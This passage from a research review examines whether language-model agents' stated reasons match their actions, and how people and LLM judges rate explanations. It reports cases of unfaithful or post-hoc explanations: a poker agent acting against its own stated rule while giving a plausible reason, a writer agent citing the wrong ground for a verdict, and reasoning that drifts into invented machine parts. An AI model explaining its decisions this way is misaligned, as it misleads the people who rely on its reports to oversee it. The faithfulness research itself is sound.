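Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, found similar limits in a panel of three agents that all ran on GPT-5.5 Chat. The agents all had access to the evidence and judged whether it supported a claim. Across six datasets, the panel's accuracy ranged from 4.4 points below a single agent's to 8.5 points above it. The single agent ran on a different model, GPT-5 mini, so these differences do not isolate the effect of debate, and the panel's messages are more informative. Second-round arguments added little to the first round,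 and two of the agents, an advocate and a domain expert, tended to make the same mistakes (error correlation of 0.86). Ji concludes that the discussion mostly changed how strict the panel was. On one dataset, the panel's rate of catching unsupported claims was 10.7 points higher than the single agent's, but its rate of accepting supported claims was 6.7 points lower.

Several differences could explain why evidence support rose in MAMM-Refine and fell in Shin's debates. The agents in MAMM-Refine had to find and fix unsupported statements, whereas the debaters had to argue about a verdict. MAMM-Refine also returns a full text, so there is no need to score a bare vote. Every prompt included the source document, so Shin's theorem does not apply to the method.

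Letting agents consult the document every time was not enough by itself. Wan and colleagues also had agents read one another's revisions and freely rewrite their own, as in an ordinary debate. Two Claude agents averaged 79.1 on MiniCheck when rewriting, compared with 82.5 when choosing between fixed candidates and 82.8 for one Claude agent working alone. A mix of Claude and GPT-4o also scored lower when rewriting (81.4 against 83.4), while two GPT-4o agents scored slightly higher (85.2 against 84.9). In the groups that included Claude, scores fell as the rewriting continued.

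## Do agents' stated reasons match what they do?

When an agent acts, for example by placing a bet or calling a tool, software can log the action and the situation without relying on anything the agent wrote. Researchers can then check whether the agent's stated reason is consistent with that record, but this does not test whether the reason is faithful.

### Poker with the reasons on record

In *TriEx*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play Texas Hold'em poker against one another and against five simple programs with fixed styles of play. Each player has two private cards, and there are up to five shared cards. Players bet before any shared cards are dealt, then again after the first three (the flop), the fourth (the turn) and the fifth (the river). A player facing a bet can match it (call), increase it (raise) or give up the hand (fold).

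The name TriEx refers to three views of each decision:

- **The agent's reason.** Before acting, the agent writes a sentence or two and fills in a short form. The form asks for its hand strength (weak, medium or strong), its attitude to risk and its goal, such as minimizing losses or bluffing. The action comes at the end of the same output.
- **Its beliefs about opponents.** After each hand, the agent rates every opponent from 0 to 1 on five traits, including aggressiveness and risk tolerance. These ratings go into its prompt for later decisions.
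- **An audit.** A rule-based program and an LLM judge compare the form with the action and with quantities that software has computed, such as the agent's chance of winning.

One of those quantities is the pot odds, the chance of winning at which a call breaks even. Suppose the pot holds 80 chips, including the opponent's latest bet, and the agent must pay 20 to call. Ignoring any later betting, the agent needs to win

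$$\frac{20}{80 + 20} = 20\ \text{percent}$$

of the time. If its chance is really 35 percent, a call gains 0.35 × 80 − 0.65 × 20 = 15 chips on average. An agent that folds and writes that its chances are too poor for the price has contradicted the numbers, and the audit can catch this however convincing the sentence sounds.

The table shows how often the audit flagged an explanation as a likely rationalization, over 2,427 decisions.

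| Stage | Decisions | LLM judge (%) | Rule-based check (%) | High-risk actions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before shared cards | 1,533 | 31 | 15 | 9 |
| Flop | 411 | 61 | 27 | 14 |
| Turn | 291 | 64 | 33 | 17 |
| River | 192 | 65 | 39 | 17 |

The remaining explanations counted as faithful or uncertain, so by the judge's figures at most 69 percent were faithful before the flop and at most 35 to 39 percent afterwards. Wang and colleagues conclude that explanations become less faithful as decisions become more complex.

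However, the audit may have counted honest mistakes as rationalizations. The judge must give a low score for hand strength whenever the agent's description differs from the computed value. An agent that raises because it wrongly believes its hand is strong therefore gets a low score, even though its explanation is faithful to its reasoning. Agents probably misjudge their hands more often once shared cards appear, which would produce a jump at the flop without any increase in rationalization. The judge must also penalize an agent for ignoring its opponent ratings, even if its explanation accurately leaves them out.

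The rule-based check has a different weakness. It flagged all 278 high-risk actions, so it did not distinguish between the explanations for them. High-risk actions became more common after the flop, which accounts for 5 to 8 points of the rise in the check's figures.

### Do the stated beliefs affect the play?

Wang and colleagues also tested whether changing the opponent ratings changes the agents' decisions. They shifted one rating by enough to turn 0.50 into about 0.92 or 0.08, left the rest of the prompt unchanged, and asked for the decision again. The action changed in 26 percent of cases when they edited aggressiveness and 27 percent when they edited risk tolerance. They report that 88 to 89 percent of results were consistent with the expected direction, and conclude that the agents' beliefs influence their decisions.

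Their control runs make this doubtful, because agents also changed many of their actions when they received the same prompt again unedited. For aggressiveness, the average change rate across the six models was 25.3 percent with an edit and 24.6 percent without one.

Opposite edits to the ratings should also push an agent's play in opposite directions, but often they did not. DeepSeek-V3.2 folded 5.0 points less often when its opponents' aggressiveness ratings were edited upward and 4.8 points less often when they were edited downward. Qwen3-32B raised more often after either edit, by 4.2 and 3.8 points. These figures are hard to reconcile with the reported consistency and leave little evidence that the ratings drove the actions.

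The ratings were fairly accurate. By the end of play, the agents' rankings of the fixed-style opponents by aggressiveness correlated with the true rankings at 0.73 to 0.83. An agent can therefore describe an opponent correctly, cite that description as its reason, and still act as it would have without the description.

### Where the judges agreed

Each of the six models also served as the judge. They did best at judging whether an agent had overestimated or underestimated an opponent's trait, with 94.8 to 99.9 percent accuracy. This task was easy because the prompt gave them both the agent's ratings and the measured statistics, so they only had to compare two rankings. When they scored how well the ratings matched the statistics, the correlation between their scores and the measured mismatch ranged from 0.12 to 0.72.

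The judges largely agreed on which of the agents' explanations were more faithful overall, though some judges gave higher scores than others. They agreed less on whether an agent had used its opponent ratings. That question bears most directly on faithfulness, but a judge cannot answer it by reading the text.

Agreement between judges also doesn't show that they were right. Wang and colleagues compared each judge's scores with those from a stricter program that checked whether the action itself was sound, given the pot odds and bet size. The correlations were only 0.29 to 0.39, and they fell to between 0.06 and 0.22 for strong hands, where the odds and bet size mattered most. A perfect match was unlikely, though, because the two measures assess different things.

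### A reason can pass the audit without being the cause

Suppose the agent with a 35 percent chance of winning calls and writes that the pot odds are favourable. This is true and fits the action, so it passes the audit. But the agent may call every small bet and mention pot odds only because poker players usually do. A researcher could test this by shrinking the pot from 80 chips to 25 while keeping the call at 20. The agent would then need a 44 percent chance of winning to break even, so if it relied on the odds, it should usually fold. TriEx includes no such test.

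A TriEx agent writes its reason before it acts, so the reason could influence the action, but the order alone does not show that it did. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid to collect a key and unlock a door. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. In the median case, its preferred move stopped changing 49 percent of the way through the reasoning. For 753 decisions, they could identify where the text explicitly committed to a move. In nearly all of these, the preference had settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens.

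The earlier reasoning may still have affected the move. The preferred move switched six times on average before it settled, and when Okcu and colleagues inserted partial reasoning from a different decision, the forced moves followed the inserted text. A TriEx agent writes only a few lines, so it could have chosen its action before writing any of them.

### The toy truck with a clutch

*Thoughts without Thinking* (Manuvinakurike, Moss and colleagues, 2025), by a team at Intel Labs, examines free-text reasoning in a pipeline designed to guide factory technicians. A lead planner decides which agents to call. A retrieval agent finds and summarizes the relevant instructions, an answer planner decides whether they are sufficient, and another agent writes an answer or a follow-up question. A safety agent then checks the response. The team tested the pipeline with questions about taking apart and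 assembling toy vehicles, and with questions that technicians said they would ask such a system.

The team ran the pipeline on three small models (7 to 14 billion parameters) and on versions of them trained to write out their reasoning. Human reviewers and GPT-4o scored the answers as correct (1), partly correct (0.5), incorrect (0) or dangerous (−1). The reasoning versions scored significantly lower. Reviewers also scored the written reasoning, and these scores correlated only weakly with the answer scores. Much of the reasoning was incomplete, both for right answers and for wrong ones.

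These scores measure quality, not faithfulness. The additional training may have changed the models in other ways, so the visible reasoning may not have caused the lower scores.

A reasoning text can seem sensible and still go wrong. In one example, the question was what a toy truck's "dump box" is connected to. The reasoning started with the toy's guide, turned to what a dump box "typically" is, and then described clutch plates and gear changes. The answer was that the dump box is part of the transmission and connects to the motor and clutch, none of which the toy's instructions mention.

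The answer follows from the reasoning, so a reader would have to compare both with the assembly instructions to find the problem. Manuvinakurike and colleagues suggest that familiar facts about real machines may have displaced the instructions, or that the retrieval agent may have failed to supply useful context. The reasoning text does not show which happened, but a log of what the retrieval agent passed on might. The drift occurred within one agent's reasoning, and the study did not test whether such text misleads the next agent.

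In another case, the system said it could communicate only in English. In its reasoning, it had inferred this from its context being in English. But when the researchers asked it a question in German, it gave a valid answer.

### Deciding when to speak

Requiring an agent to reason visibly can change its decisions. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studied an assistant that follows a group conversation and must decide at each point whether to speak or stay silent. It might speak, for example, because the group has accepted an incorrect deadline. The study tested Qwen3-8B, which can run with or without visible reasoning, on 400 moments from synthetic conversations. Judging from the published error rates, the assistant should have spoken at 38 of them.

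The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for speaking and for staying silent, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Version of the model | Visible reasoning | Macro-F1 | Spoke when it should have been silent (%) | Silent when it should have spoken (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0.096 | 98.9 | 2.6 |
| Original | Yes | 0.536 | 23.2 | 57.9 |
| Fine-tuned on decisions | No | 0.620 | 27.6 | 7.9 |
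| Fine-tuned on decisions | Yes | 0.367 | 62.4 | 23.7 |
| Reinforcement learning for accuracy | Yes | 0.520 | 32.9 | 39.5 |

The best version, which decided directly and gave no reason, missed 3 of the 38 opportunities to speak, while the original model with visible reasoning missed 22. Mendi and Bent describe this as a trade-off between capability and auditability.

The comparison is uneven, because the direct version had been trained on the task and the reasoning version had not. In the original model, visible reasoning helped greatly, since without it the model spoke almost every time. The evidence for a trade-off is that no attempt to train the reasoning version brought it up to 0.620. That may be a limitation of the training methods, and the full set of experiments was run on only one small model.

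In other tasks, reasoning can bring an agent's actions closer to its judgments. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested models on tasks that all required an external tool. Without reasoning, Qwen3-235B often recognised that it needed a tool but failed to call one. This was more common, by 42.6 percentage points, than calling a tool despite judging that it didn't need one. In the reasoning version, the difference was 2.0 points.

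Mendi and Bent also tested whether the visible reasoning influenced the decision to speak. Cutting it off halfway changed 27.7 percent of the decisions, while replacing it with neutral filler changed 40.3 percent. The filler changed decisions because disrupting the usual format pushed the model back towards speaking every time. Truncation tests therefore need a filler control to separate this effect from the effect of losing content. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning preserved 12.6 points more of the original decisions than filler did, which is modest evidence that the content mattered.

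Classifiers trained on the model's internal activations supported this. Three quarters of the way through the reasoning, they predicted the decision about as well as a classifier that saw only the conversation (0.64 to 0.68 against 0.63, where 0.5 is chance). By the end of the reasoning, they scored 0.976. They scored 0.997 on the directly trained version before it had written anything. The reasoning version apparently decided late, unlike the model in the grid world, though the two studies used different tasks and different ways of detecting a decision.

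The reasons themselves were hard to assess. An LLM sorted each explanation into one of five categories, such as correcting a fact or supplying missing data, and its choice matched the dataset's label 38 percent of the time. Two people who sorted 120 of the explanations also agreed with each other only 38 percent of the time. If readers cannot agree on which reason an explanation gives, researchers cannot reliably test whether it matches what the agent did.

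### What structured reasons add

Agents' reasons need less interpretation when a structured format makes them state each decision and its basis in separate, labelled fields. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) measured how much difference this makes, again in poker. Earlier, *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Lin et al.) had described a "knowing–doing" gap, in which models' actions diverge from their reasoning.

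Wang first used a program to infer each agent's intended action from phrases in its free text, such as "should raise". By this method, Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicted itself in 26.4 percent of the decisions the program could interpret, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 22.0 percent. The rates fell to 0.7 and 1.8 percent when the program read a labelled decision line instead. Most of the apparent contradictions arose because the free text discussed several possible actions and the program picked the wrong one.

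The low rates are not strong evidence of faithfulness. An agent that has just written "call" on a decision line will naturally call, whatever its reasons were. More labels allow a more demanding check. In a further experiment, each agent had to state its estimated chance of winning, the pot odds, the rule it was applying and its decision. In one hand, Haiku gave these values:

| Line | What the agent wrote |
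|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 0.42 |
| Pot odds | 0.167 |
| Rule | Fold if the chance is below the pot odds; raise if it exceeds them by more than 0.05; otherwise call |
| Decision | Call |

By its own rule, the agent should have raised, since 0.42 is well above 0.217. Its free-text explanation was that a call was profitable at these odds but its hand was too marginal for a raise. This sounds reasonable and agrees with the pot odds, so someone who read only the explanation would have no reason to doubt it. But the agent didn't follow its labelled rule, so something else determined the decision.

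Such cases made up about a third of Haiku's errors that Wang could classify, and in 99.5 percent of them the agent acted more cautiously than its rule required. When the prompt told the agent to apply the rule mechanically, even with a weak-looking hand, the share of all decisions that broke the rule fell from 13.9 to 6.8 percent. The agent's caution may have been good poker, because the rule is crude and raising against several opponents is not always wise, but the rule line was still wrong as an explanation of what the agent did. Misapplied rules made up only 8 percent of DeepSeek-Reasoner's errors, so the problem varies between models.

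Outside games, there is usually no equivalent of pot odds, but software can record which tools an agent used. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes having agents log their intent for each step, which a program compares with independently recorded tool calls. For example, if an agent investigating a network failure reports that it ruled out a fault in the domain name system, the program can look for a query that would have tested this. It can also find calls that the agent invented, concealed or described with the wrong inputs. A matching record confirms that the agent ran the check, but the agent may have settled on its diagnosis before running it.

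## Can people and LLM judges recognise a faithful explanation?

Checking an explanation against a log works only when software has recorded something relevant. Most published quality scores come from people or LLM judges who read and rate the explanation. These raters see the text but not the process behind it, which limits what their ratings can measure.

### What the usual rubrics measure

A rubric is a list of criteria with a scale for each. In the three-agent vote, two agents rejected a claim because its date was wrong, but a writer agent then reported that the claim was false "because the source is unreliable". If the source does have a record of errors and the report cites that record, the report would score well on all the common criteria even though it gives the wrong reason for the verdict.

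| Criterion | Typical question | The misleading report |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Can a reader follow it? | Gives one plain reason |
| Completeness | Does it cover the main points? | Names the problem and documents it |
| Coherence | Does the reason fit the conclusion? | An unreliable source is a ground for doubt |
| Evidence | Do the documents support its statements? | They confirm the source's past errors |
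| Usefulness | Does it help the reader? | Warns the reader about the source |

A rater who also had the intervention test results would mark the report down, because those results showed that the verdict depended on the date, not the source. Without them, the evidence criterion measures evidence support and the other criteria measure plausibility.

Putting the word "faithful" in a rubric does not enable judges to recognise a faithful explanation. In their annotation sheet, Shen and colleagues asked experts whether a chain of thought reflected the model's "internal reasoning process", although the experts could judge only the text. The experts could also answer "uncertain", which would often be the most accurate answer for a fluent chain of thought.

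### How often do raters agree?

If raters disagree about the same explanations, their scores cannot be a reliable measure of anything. Raw agreement is a poor guide, though, because people who guess will sometimes agree too. Cohen's kappa corrects for this when there are two raters:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Fleiss's kappa extends the measure to more than two raters.

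Shin recruited eleven people to rate how well the evidence supported each explanation. Ten rated 30 items from FEVER in Korean, and three rated 200 items from SciFact in English; two people were in both groups. They scored each item from 1 to 5 and marked whether the explanation contained an unsupported claim.

On the five-point scale, Fleiss's kappa was at most 0.018. In the English group, pairs of raters gave the same score 22.2 percent of the time, against 21.7 percent expected by chance, so kappa was about 0.006. All three raters agreed on 4.5 percent of the items, compared with the 4 percent expected if three people chose at random among five scores.

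Fleiss's kappa treats ratings of 3 and 4 as disagreeing as much as ratings of 1 and 5, so it can understate agreement on a scale. But small differences can't explain the whole result, since the English raters disagreed by the maximum amount on a quarter of the items.

Some raters also used the scale very differently. In the Korean group, one person gave an average score of 1.97 and found an unsupported claim in every explanation, while another averaged 4.68 and found one in only 5 percent. These were the two people who also rated the English items, with averages of 2.77 and 3.28. Shin interprets the shifts as a sign that individual raters are unstable. This was not a true repeat test, because both the language and the items had changed, but the two averages moved in opposite directions, which a simple difference in quality between the two sets would not produce.

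### Why did another audit reach 0.77?

In Zhang and Wu's message-intervention audit, two annotators judged whether the displayed evidence supported an answer and its rationale. They agreed on 88 percent of 50 items (kappa = 0.77). Shin's raters also had the evidence, but they had to read a multi-step argument, break it into separate claims and turn the result into a score from 1 to 5.

Some of Shin's raters agreed more on a yes-or-no judgment than on a five-point scale. For pairs in the English group, kappa ranged from 0.146 to 0.583 on the yes-or-no judgment, compared with −0.012 to 0.028 on the scale. In the Korean group, agreement stayed near zero on both, so a yes-or-no format alone is not enough to produce agreement.

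The choice of items probably explains part of the remaining gap. Zhang and Wu deliberately included many diagnostic cases, such as rationales with a swapped fact, and a definite error is easier to agree on than a vague weakness. A varied sample also lowers the agreement expected by chance, which was about 48 percent in their audit. In *ragR* (2026), a study of a tool for scoring evidence support, two annotators agreed on 95.4 percent of statements in one experiment, but kappa was only 0.604 because nearly all of the statements were supported, and the annotators would have agreed on about 88 percent by chance.

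Even a kappa of 0.77 shows only that people can agree on evidence support, which they can check by reading. It does not measure whether they could agree, or be right, about what caused an answer.

### Do explanations help people notice wrong answers?

Ratings matter less if explanations still help people decide when to trust a system. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high-school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

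The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answers. The other four groups also saw either the model's chain of thought, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. A different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the arguments afterwards.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers (%) | Accepted wrong answers (%) | Found it helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer (%) |
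|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | n/a |
| Chain of thought | 75.0 | 54.0 | 56.5 |
| Summary of the chain | 66.0 | 51.0 | 64.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 83.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 72.4 |

Palod and colleagues found that one-sided arguments made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Chains of thought raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The results therefore support the paper's conclusion, that both kinds of explanation persuade people regardless of whether the answer is right, only for one-sided arguments. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which the paper calls "false trust", was highest when people saw no explanation, at 47.3 percent, and was between 40.9 and 43.9 percent in the other groups.

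People shown arguments for and against were best at rejecting wrong answers, but each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so a 7-point difference could easily be due to chance.

The last column, which bears most directly on faithfulness, shows how often participants said that an explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said so most often about a defence of the answer that a different model had written afterwards, and least often about the chain of thought, the only text that DeepSeek-R1 had produced on the way to its answer. The chain of thought may not have been faithful either, and a long, meandering text is harder to learn from. But participants clearly did not use this question to distinguish a record of the process from a defence written later. A writer agent that justifies a verdict after a vote produces the kind of text they preferred.

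People were also more trusting when they found an explanation helpful. They accepted 86.7 percent of answers when they found the chain of thought helpful and 35.6 percent when they found it unhelpful. They were less accurate at judging whether an answer was correct when they found the chain helpful (55.8 percent, compared with 66.7 percent when they found it unhelpful).

### Can an LLM judge tell which steps mattered?

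LLM judges are cheaper than people and may be more consistent. Shin gave six of them 15 of the rated items, for which the theory predicted unfaithful reasoning. The human raters flagged none of the 15 as unfaithful, while the models flagged six on average. However, the theory's prediction was the only evidence that these explanations were unfaithful. The models were also not tested on a matching set of sound explanations, which they might have flagged just as often.

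Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, compared judges with an experimental measure. They stopped a model's chain of thought at each step and generated 50 new continuations from that point, then counted how many reached the model's original answer. If *s* is the text before a step and *a* is the step, its importance is

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

where $V(s)$ is the chance of reaching the original answer without committing to the step, and $Q(s,a)$ is the chance once the step is in place.

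In one geometry problem, the model's reasoning included two sentences about a possible mistake that look equally important to a reader. The first was about the problem setup, and the chance of the model reaching its final answer did not change. The second was about the coordinates of point A, where the model found a sign error, and the chance rose from about 52 to 94 percent.

Du and colleagues counted a step as consequential if they were at least 95 percent confident that it changed this chance by more than 10 points. Only about 2 percent of the steps qualified. They asked four Qwen models to rate every step's importance and measured how well the ratings singled out the consequential ones. The best judge did better than random guessing, but its score was about a ninth of the highest score possible given the noise in the measurements. On a separate set of competition problems, it was about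 a sixth.

Training judges on the measured values helped, mainly when the final answer was wrong. The trained judges reached about half of the achievable score on responses with wrong answers, but only 10 to 20 percent on those with correct answers. One reason may be that wrong answers often depended on the step that stated the final answer, which is easy to spot.

Some of the gap comes from the definition of importance. A step can be logically necessary and still score zero, because the model would almost certainly have written something equivalent anyway. A judge that marks such a step as important because the argument needs it therefore mispredicts the model's behaviour. The main comparison also used mathematics solutions from a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and the judges had at most 32 billion parameters. Larger judges did better, so current frontier models might narrow the gap.

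The same method shows that a suggested answer can make a model's written reasoning largely irrelevant to its answer. On 100 questions about moral blame, 58 percent of responses contained at least one consequential step, meaning one that made much difference to the answer. When the prompt included a suggested answer, only 15 percent did, although the model still wrote out its reasoning.

### Judge scores and token probabilities in a debate

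A model's probabilities may offer another check on a judge. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing three things in a two-agent debate: the probability that each agent assigned to the tokens it wrote, an LLM judge's score for its reasoning, and the accuracy of the final answer. So far, the researchers have reported only how the first two compare, and only for essay scoring.

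One GPT-4o-mini agent argued for an essay's strengths and another challenged the essay. GPT-5 mini then gave each argument three scores from 1 to 3, for following instructions, justifying its claims and citing specific evidence. The total was between 3 and 9, or 0 if the judge found a critical failure such as invented evidence.

Token probabilities were only loosely related to the judge's scores, with an average rank correlation of 0.335 for the supportive agent and 0.177 for the critic. They ranked an argument with a critical failure as more suspicious than a sound one 80.4 percent of the time for the supportive agent and 63.4 percent of the time for the critic.

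Even these modest figures are probably too high, because each is the best result from a search over many ways of summarizing the probabilities. In the companion paper *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026), the best summary for the supportive agent was the median over the whole response on one set of essays, but the spread over the first three tokens on the other. A user would therefore not know in advance which summary to choose.

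Even a high correlation would not have validated the judge, because fluent, conventional prose tends to consist of probable tokens, and a judge may reward that kind of prose too. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that both measures could be capturing post-hoc rationalization. Without the accuracy results, there is no evidence yet that debates with higher-scoring arguments reach better answers.

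### The same answer with and without the peers

Judges of multi-agent systems can rate an agent's answer with or without reading the other agents' messages. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) measured how this choice affects ratings in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*. An agent answered a question in one to three sentences, read six statements attributed to different named people, and answered again. The statements were all correct, all wrong or evenly split. LLM judges then rated the final answer for truthfulness from 1 to 5, once without seeing the statements and once with them.

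The experiment used 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. Four small open models served as both agents and judges, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini also judged answers on one benchmark, TruthfulQA. Guerra and colleagues modelled the tendency of judge *j* to give answer *i* a high rating as

$$\mu = \alpha_j(\theta_i - \beta_j) + \gamma_j d$$

where $\theta_i$ is the answer's quality, $\alpha_j$ is how sharply the judge distinguishes good answers from bad ones, and $\beta_j$ is its severity. The last term applies only when the judge sees the peers, with *d* equal to 1 if they are all correct, 0 if they are split and −1 if they are all wrong. A judge unaffected by whether the peers were right would have a $\gamma_j$ of zero.

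On TruthfulQA, seeing six correct peers multiplied Mistral-7B's odds of giving a higher rating by about 1.9 (a log-odds change of 0.637), and seeing six wrong ones divided them by the same amount, even though the answer being rated was identical. Gemma, Llama and both GPT models shifted in the opposite direction, while Qwen hardly shifted. Two research teams could therefore reach different conclusions about the same debate if they used different judges or gave them different parts of the transcript.

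The four open judges also disagreed when they saw only the answer. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.235. To test whether the ratings reflected correctness, Guerra and colleagues had the judges rate answers already known to be right or wrong. Right answers averaged 3.91 and wrong answers 2.32, a gap of 1.59 points. When the judges also received the correct answer, the gap grew to 3.30 points.

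The ratings were of answers, not explanations, and the researchers wrote the peers' statements themselves. But faithfulness should be harder to judge than truthfulness, and there is rarely an answer key for what caused a model's decision.

### Making ratings more dependable

Narrower questions improve agreement when the text contains the answer. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two people labelled a small language model's replies on a five-level rubric, with a kappa of 0.45. Kappa rose to 0.68 when the researchers reduced the rubric to whether the reply contained a correction, although this figure comes from only 25 replies. Agreement can also be high with five labels. Five annotators in *Thinking Inertia* (2026) labelled the kind of reasoning a text contained and reached an alpha of 0.873, since they could point to the words that justified each label. Narrow questions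 can still be hard. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), Gemini judged five links in the reasoning of robot-control models, and its agreement with the human majority ranged from a kappa of 0.385 to 0.720, depending on the link.

Blind rating removes influences unrelated to the text. The experiment by Guerra and colleagues is the best evidence for it. Different judges' ratings shifted in opposite directions, so no standard correction could replace blind rating. Guerra and colleagues suggest that a judge first rate an answer blind, then record whether seeing the interaction changes the rating. The second stage is essential for explanations of a group decision, because a rater can't tell whether a report describes a vote correctly without seeing the vote.

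The case for using judges from other model families is weaker. In *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (2026), Claude and Gemini each judged whether the reasoning in 400 outputs was fully correct, and their kappas with a human annotator were 0.89 and 0.91. Agreement between two developers' models makes it less likely that a result reflects one model's preferences, but it does not remove every bias. When Guerra and colleagues excluded ratings where the judge and agent came from the same family, the direction of the peer effect stayed the same in all 12 combinations of judge and benchmark.

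Ranks can be more stable than absolute scores because they cancel out differences in how harshly judges score. The evidence comes from automatic scoring, where three of Shin's similarity measures ranked the explanation methods in nearly the same order (correlations of 0.94 or more). But a stable ranking may still reflect the wrong property. For example, FActScore and Shin's own score gave opposite results for SocraSynth debate.

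Only intervention tests connect ratings of an explanation to the process that produced the answer. *RFEval* (2026) inserts flawed reasoning into a model's chain of thought and examines how the model continues. People or an LLM judge then label what they can see in the text, such as which answer it favours and whether it identifies the flaw. Pairs of people agreed on these labels with kappas of 0.921 and 0.700, and the LLM agreed with people about equally well. The raters don't have to guess whether the reasoning affected the answer, because the researchers can compare the answers with and without the insertion.

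The same approach can test a judge before anyone relies on it. A researcher can collect explanations whose causes an intervention has already established, hide the results, and count how many the judge classifies correctly. The computation required limits the number of such cases. Du and colleagues' method needs about 5,000 continuations for a chain of 100 steps, so a developer could test a sample of explanations this way, but not every explanation that users read.

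## How are explanation quality, accuracy and cost measured together?

A developer choosing between one agent and several needs to know how often each system is right, how good its explanations are and how much it costs to run. Few studies measure all three on the same queries, and those that score explanations usually don't score their faithfulness.

### Counting each quantity

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a fixed set of tasks, scored by the same rule for every system. An explanation score is harder to interpret because its name may not make clear what it measures. For example, the "faithfulness" score in *Loyal Agents* (2026) measures evidence support.

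Scores for different properties can diverge widely, as Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, found when language models explained the decisions of a separate game-playing program. They derived predictions from each explanation about what the program would do in altered situations, then ran the program to check. A plain language model's explanations scored 0.98 out of 1 for relevance and 0.99 for fluency, but only 14 percent of the predictions were right. When the system tested its draft claims against the program before answering, 46 percent were right, while relevance and fluency hardly changed. A study that had scored only relevance and fluency would have missed the improvement. (The explanations were of another program's decisions, so the experiment does not show whether a language model can describe its own reasoning.)

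Cost has several units. *PACE* lists six resources to record: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, delay, independent attempts, and calls to tools or outside checkers. Money depends on which tokens a system uses. *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (2026) calculates a relative cost as

$$\text{Cost} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(c^{\text{in}}_{m_i}T^{\text{in}}_i + c^{\text{out}}_{m_i}T^{\text{out}}_i\right)$$

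where call *i* uses model $m_i$, reads $T^{\text{in}}_i$ tokens and writes $T^{\text{out}}_i$, and each *c* is a relative weight, based on list prices, for a token that the model reads or writes. With actual prices in place of the weights, the same formula gives the cost in money. Delay follows yet another pattern, because agents that work in parallel add to the bill without adding much to the wait.

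### Giving the single agent the same budget

Five agents that debate for two rounds make ten model calls. If they do better than one agent that answers once, the gain could come from the discussion or from the extra attempts. *PACE* separates the two using published results for 14 combinations of model and benchmark. On average, a majority vote over the five agents' answers before any discussion was right 74.7 percent of the time, compared with 71.5 percent for debate and 67.0 percent for a single answer.

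Even that vote had a smaller budget than the debate, since debaters also have to read one another's messages. For *K* agents and *T* rounds, the number of independent samples that would use as many tokens as the debate is

$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r$$

where *r* is the share of a sample's tokens that the model writes instead of reads. If the question and the answer each take 300 tokens, *r* is 0.5. Five agents debating for two rounds then use as many tokens as 10 + 20 × 0.5 = 20 independent samples.

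Matching the resources used by a multi-agent system and its baseline exactly is often impossible, but an unequal comparison may still support a conclusion. To show that communication helps, the system has to beat a baseline that used at least as much of the chosen resource. To rule out a gain, it is enough that a baseline did equally well without using more of that resource than the system. *PACE* re-examined nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single answer. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared against a baseline that combined several samples. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so this proportion may not hold for the field as a whole.

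Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five multi-agent designs on questions that require several facts, giving each the same budget of thinking tokens. The single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning. They also found that systems with the same budget did not always use the same amount of it. With Gemini 2.5, the visible reasoning from a single call levelled off well below the budget, while a multi-agent version made several calls and produced more. Asking the single agent to analyse the question before answering mostly improved its results on Gemini.

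Using several agents is easier to justify when no single agent can see all the evidence. *PACE* tested this with a small Llama model, giving each of five agents only some of the clues. The agents answered 18.2 percent of the questions correctly when they debated and 1.0 percent when they voted, with nearly the same token budget. But both results were worse than random guessing (25 percent), and one agent with all the clues scored 92.5 percent using about a thirtieth of the tokens.

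The same principle should apply to explanations. If a multi-agent system uses tokens to review its report, the single agent should get as many tokens to check its own. In MAMM-Refine, a single agent following the same correction steps achieved most of the improvement in evidence support.

### Accuracy and tokens

*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It used a common framework called BenchAgent to run a single agent and six multi-agent systems on 3,302 tasks from ten benchmarks, three times each. The tasks covered mathematics, reading, coding, general reasoning and following instructions. Every system used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025.

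| System | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per task | Tokens relative to the single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoAgent | 79.70 | 30,037 | 1.27 |
| Single agent | 76.65 | 23,713 | 1.00 |
| ChatEval | 74.94 | 103,023 | 4.34 |
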